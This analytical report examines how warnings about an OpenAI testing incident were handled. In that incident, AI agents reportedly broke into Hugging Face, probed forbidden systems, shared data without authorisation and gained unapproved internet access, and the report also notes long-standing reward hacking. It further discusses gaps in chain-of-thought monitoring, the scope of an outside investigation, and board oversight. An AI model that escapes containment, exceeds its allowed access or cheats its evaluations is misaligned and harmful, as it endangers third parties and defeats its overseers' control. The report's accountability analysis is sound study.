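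No public evidence suggests that the responders wanted to hide what they had found. What they wrote on June 27, and whom they sent it to, would be much better evidence of their intent than the outcome. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight does make the message board look more ominous than it did in May, but it is a weaker excuse for restarting the tests on July 7, after a takeover of one of OpenAI's own systems.

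On June 27, the burden of proof seems to have been on whoever wanted to stop, as it was before both shuttle accidents, when engineers had to prove the danger. One of the changes OpenAI announced would put that burden on whoever wants to continue. Under the new procedure, if its safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

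### Two employees' e-mails to executives

On September 29 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, had e-mailed top executives months before the incident. According to the article, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterward.

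The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the warning and the reply exist. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, whom the newspaper did not name because they weren't allowed to speak publicly. Readers also don't know how specific the e-mails were. A warning that agents were getting onto the internet would be far more serious than a general complaint that monitoring was thin.

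The employees' warning reached people who could have acted on it, and they said no. The newspaper's word "ignored" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the warning got an answer. Some researchers call this kind of response to a warning the "deaf effect".

Turning down a warning is not a cover-up, because it doesn't hide anything. The executives' reply would be part of a cover-up only if they understood that the models were dangerous and kept this from people who should have known, such as the directors. There is no public evidence that they did, and they might have written the same reply if they sincerely thought the existing precautions were good enough.

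Based on what is known, the executives were negligent, or reckless if the e-mails described a serious risk. Their conduct partly resembles willful blindness, since an executive who refuses to have the models monitored will learn less about what they do. But no public evidence shows that these executives thought the danger very probable, and the reason they reportedly gave was the release schedule.

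In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) called for OpenAI's management to be replaced and compared the case to the Ford Pinto. The comparison goes further than the evidence, because Ford put a price on the expected deaths in a memo, while nobody has published a document in which OpenAI's executives weighed the risk of a break-in against a launch date.

These two e-mails identified the right weakness, though they may not have stood out among the many worried e-mails that large companies receive. OpenAI has systems that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and look for signs of misbehavior. Before the incident, it had used them mainly on models that wrote code for its own staff. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI estimates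 that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have been enough time to stop the tests. Estimates like this tend to be generous, because the people making them already know what to look for.

Monitoring was also practical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses in which models have access to tools. This was within four months of the incident, which makes it harder to argue that the employees had wanted something unreasonable.

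The e-mails could easily have reached the executives but not the directors, because California's rule on quarterly reports to directors does not cover ordinary e-mail. OpenAI's promise to consider only its mission in safety decisions binds the company's directors, so an executive who cites a release date is not clearly breaking it, but a director who had seen the exchange should have asked about it.

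The newspaper also reported warnings from independent security researchers, who said they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed its code and users' chats. They said the company at first disregarded their warnings. The flaws were unrelated to the tests, so the researchers' account doesn't corroborate the e-mails, but it does make it more plausible that OpenAI was slow to act on security warnings in general.

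### Whether OpenAI had come to accept such behavior

Normalization of deviance may explain these missed warnings. OpenAI's researchers were used to reward hacking, in which a model cheats by finding an unintended way to get a high score, such as looking up the answer instead of working it out. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem that affects every leading model, and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Someone who has watched models cheat for years, without anyone outside the company being harmed, may not be alarmed when it happens again.

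The events of May to July fit Vaughan's cycle less well. At NASA, the same officials reviewed the O-ring damage before successive flights and formally accepted a little more each time. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about the message board, so they could not have become accustomed to it. Their response was also stronger than the one in June, when the advice was to let the test run. There is no record that anyone relaxed the rules, and unapproved internet access was still forbidden in July.

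The advice of June 27 comes closest to an acceptance, but one decision isn't enough to show a pattern. If the logs turned out to contain a series of similar alarms that staff had closed with the same comment, normalization would become a much better explanation.

For now, Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, fits better because the team in May, the responders in June and the leaders in July each had only part of the information. The restart on July 7 differs from NASA's decisions to keep launching the shuttle after O-ring damage, because NASA's managers knew about the earlier damage.

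As before the Challenger disaster, there was also a comparison that nobody had made. After the incident, OpenAI used its newest methods to review the records of millions of training and test runs. In one training run that helped produce the main model involved, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. These trends would have been a strong warning, and the evidence for them was already in OpenAI's records.

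This case differs from that of the shuttle, whose temperature data fitted on one page. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to suspect the behavior first and then search an enormous quantity of text for it. The finding did not exist until after the harm, so nobody could have suppressed it or failed to pass it on. The failure was in not looking, and the two employees had apparently complained about that.

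### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that specialize in the risks of advanced AI, to study the agents' behavior. Their report was independent in some important ways, because they took no payment from OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

The independent investigators could not investigate the warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to July 13, and that virtually all of the data came from that week. This period begins on the day the tests resumed and ends six days before the alarm that led to the discovery. It excludes the sightings in May, the advice of June 27 and the crash.

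A longer period would not have helped much, because the agreement with OpenAI limited the study to how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The two groups therefore had no mandate to ask who had known what.

OpenAI may have chosen those limits for good reasons. A week of transcripts was a lot to review in what METR and Redwood call a brief investigation, and that week included the break-in. They also disclosed what they had left out. The limits are misleading only if someone cites the study as evidence that outsiders have checked how OpenAI handled the warnings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not try to confirm its claims.

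Apart from the two employees' e-mails, nearly everything the public knows about how the warnings traveled inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Much of its account is embarrassing, and a company trying to protect itself would hardly have invented the June 27 advice. As with Anton Valukas's report on General Motors, the admissions are easier to trust than the reassurances. The claim that leaders did not know about the message board is harder to trust because it favors those leaders. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI has said little about which findings CrowdStrike checked.

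Other investigators may be able to learn more, since government bodies can generally demand documents and sworn answers. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of several states, including California and Florida. Nguyen and colleagues worry that these inquiries will focus on "rogue" agents and overlook the decisions of the managers who ran the tests. Their concern is reasonable, since the most detailed outside study so far covered only the agents.

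### Three dismissals in October

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

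A week later the three published a four-page letter denying this. They said they had not leaked concerns to The Information, a news site, about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model, or acted improperly in their dealings with METR. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access.

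According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The former employees' own accounts of why they lost their jobs differ:

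- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of looking at an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

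If Korbak's account is right, his dismissal was connected to METR, whatever OpenAI said in public. Both sides could still be partly correct, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with an outside auditor. Outsiders can't judge whether a breach was the real reason without knowing what information Korbak shared, what the rules allowed, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches, and none of that is public.

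The dismissals are also weak evidence about the missed warnings, which came months earlier. The same was true of Thiokol's alleged sidelining of Boisjoly and McDonald after the Challenger accident. By Forlini's account, the letter's two main themes are the monitoring of advanced models and the work of outside auditors. Neither is an accusation that OpenAI hid what it had learned about the incident.

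The dismissals could have a larger effect on the next warning. Employees can become more careful without knowing why a colleague was dismissed, and the less a company explains, the more they have to guess. In Morrison and Milliken's theory, organizational silence spreads through stories like this. In their letter, the three dismissed employees say that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three had a grievance, but they also knew the staff well. Even if the company was entirely justified in dismissing them, other employees could still become less willing to speak up.

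The fear about METR has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three former employees addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee, which can delay or halt a release, has therefore received at least one account of OpenAI's safety culture that did not pass through the company's managers. It is much less clear what reached the committee before the incident.

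OpenAI's public statements concern the role of its Safety and Security Committee after the incident. On July 24 a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The technical report adds that the investigation and repairs were subject to OpenAI's usual safety governance and describes the committee as providing independent oversight. It does not mention whether anyone told the committee about the sightings in May, the June alarm or the crash.

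The campaign group Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models or had played any part in the decisions that followed. It asked OpenAI to answer in the first annual mission report required by the agreement with the attorneys general.

If the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board in early July, the committee is unlikely to have learned of it from them. The committee could still have heard about the crash, which those leaders knew about, or the employees' e-mails, which had gone to top executives. If executives chose not to pass on the e-mails, their reasons would matter, as they did when Mulloy and Reinartz did not tell Aldrich about the O-rings.

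The committee might also have focused on the wrong models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May about delaying models that were headed for release. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review held only before launches would not have covered it. The committee's authority extends to safety practices in general, so it could have asked how OpenAI contained its internal models. But someone would have had to put the subject on the agenda, as with Boeing's directors before the first 737 MAX crash.
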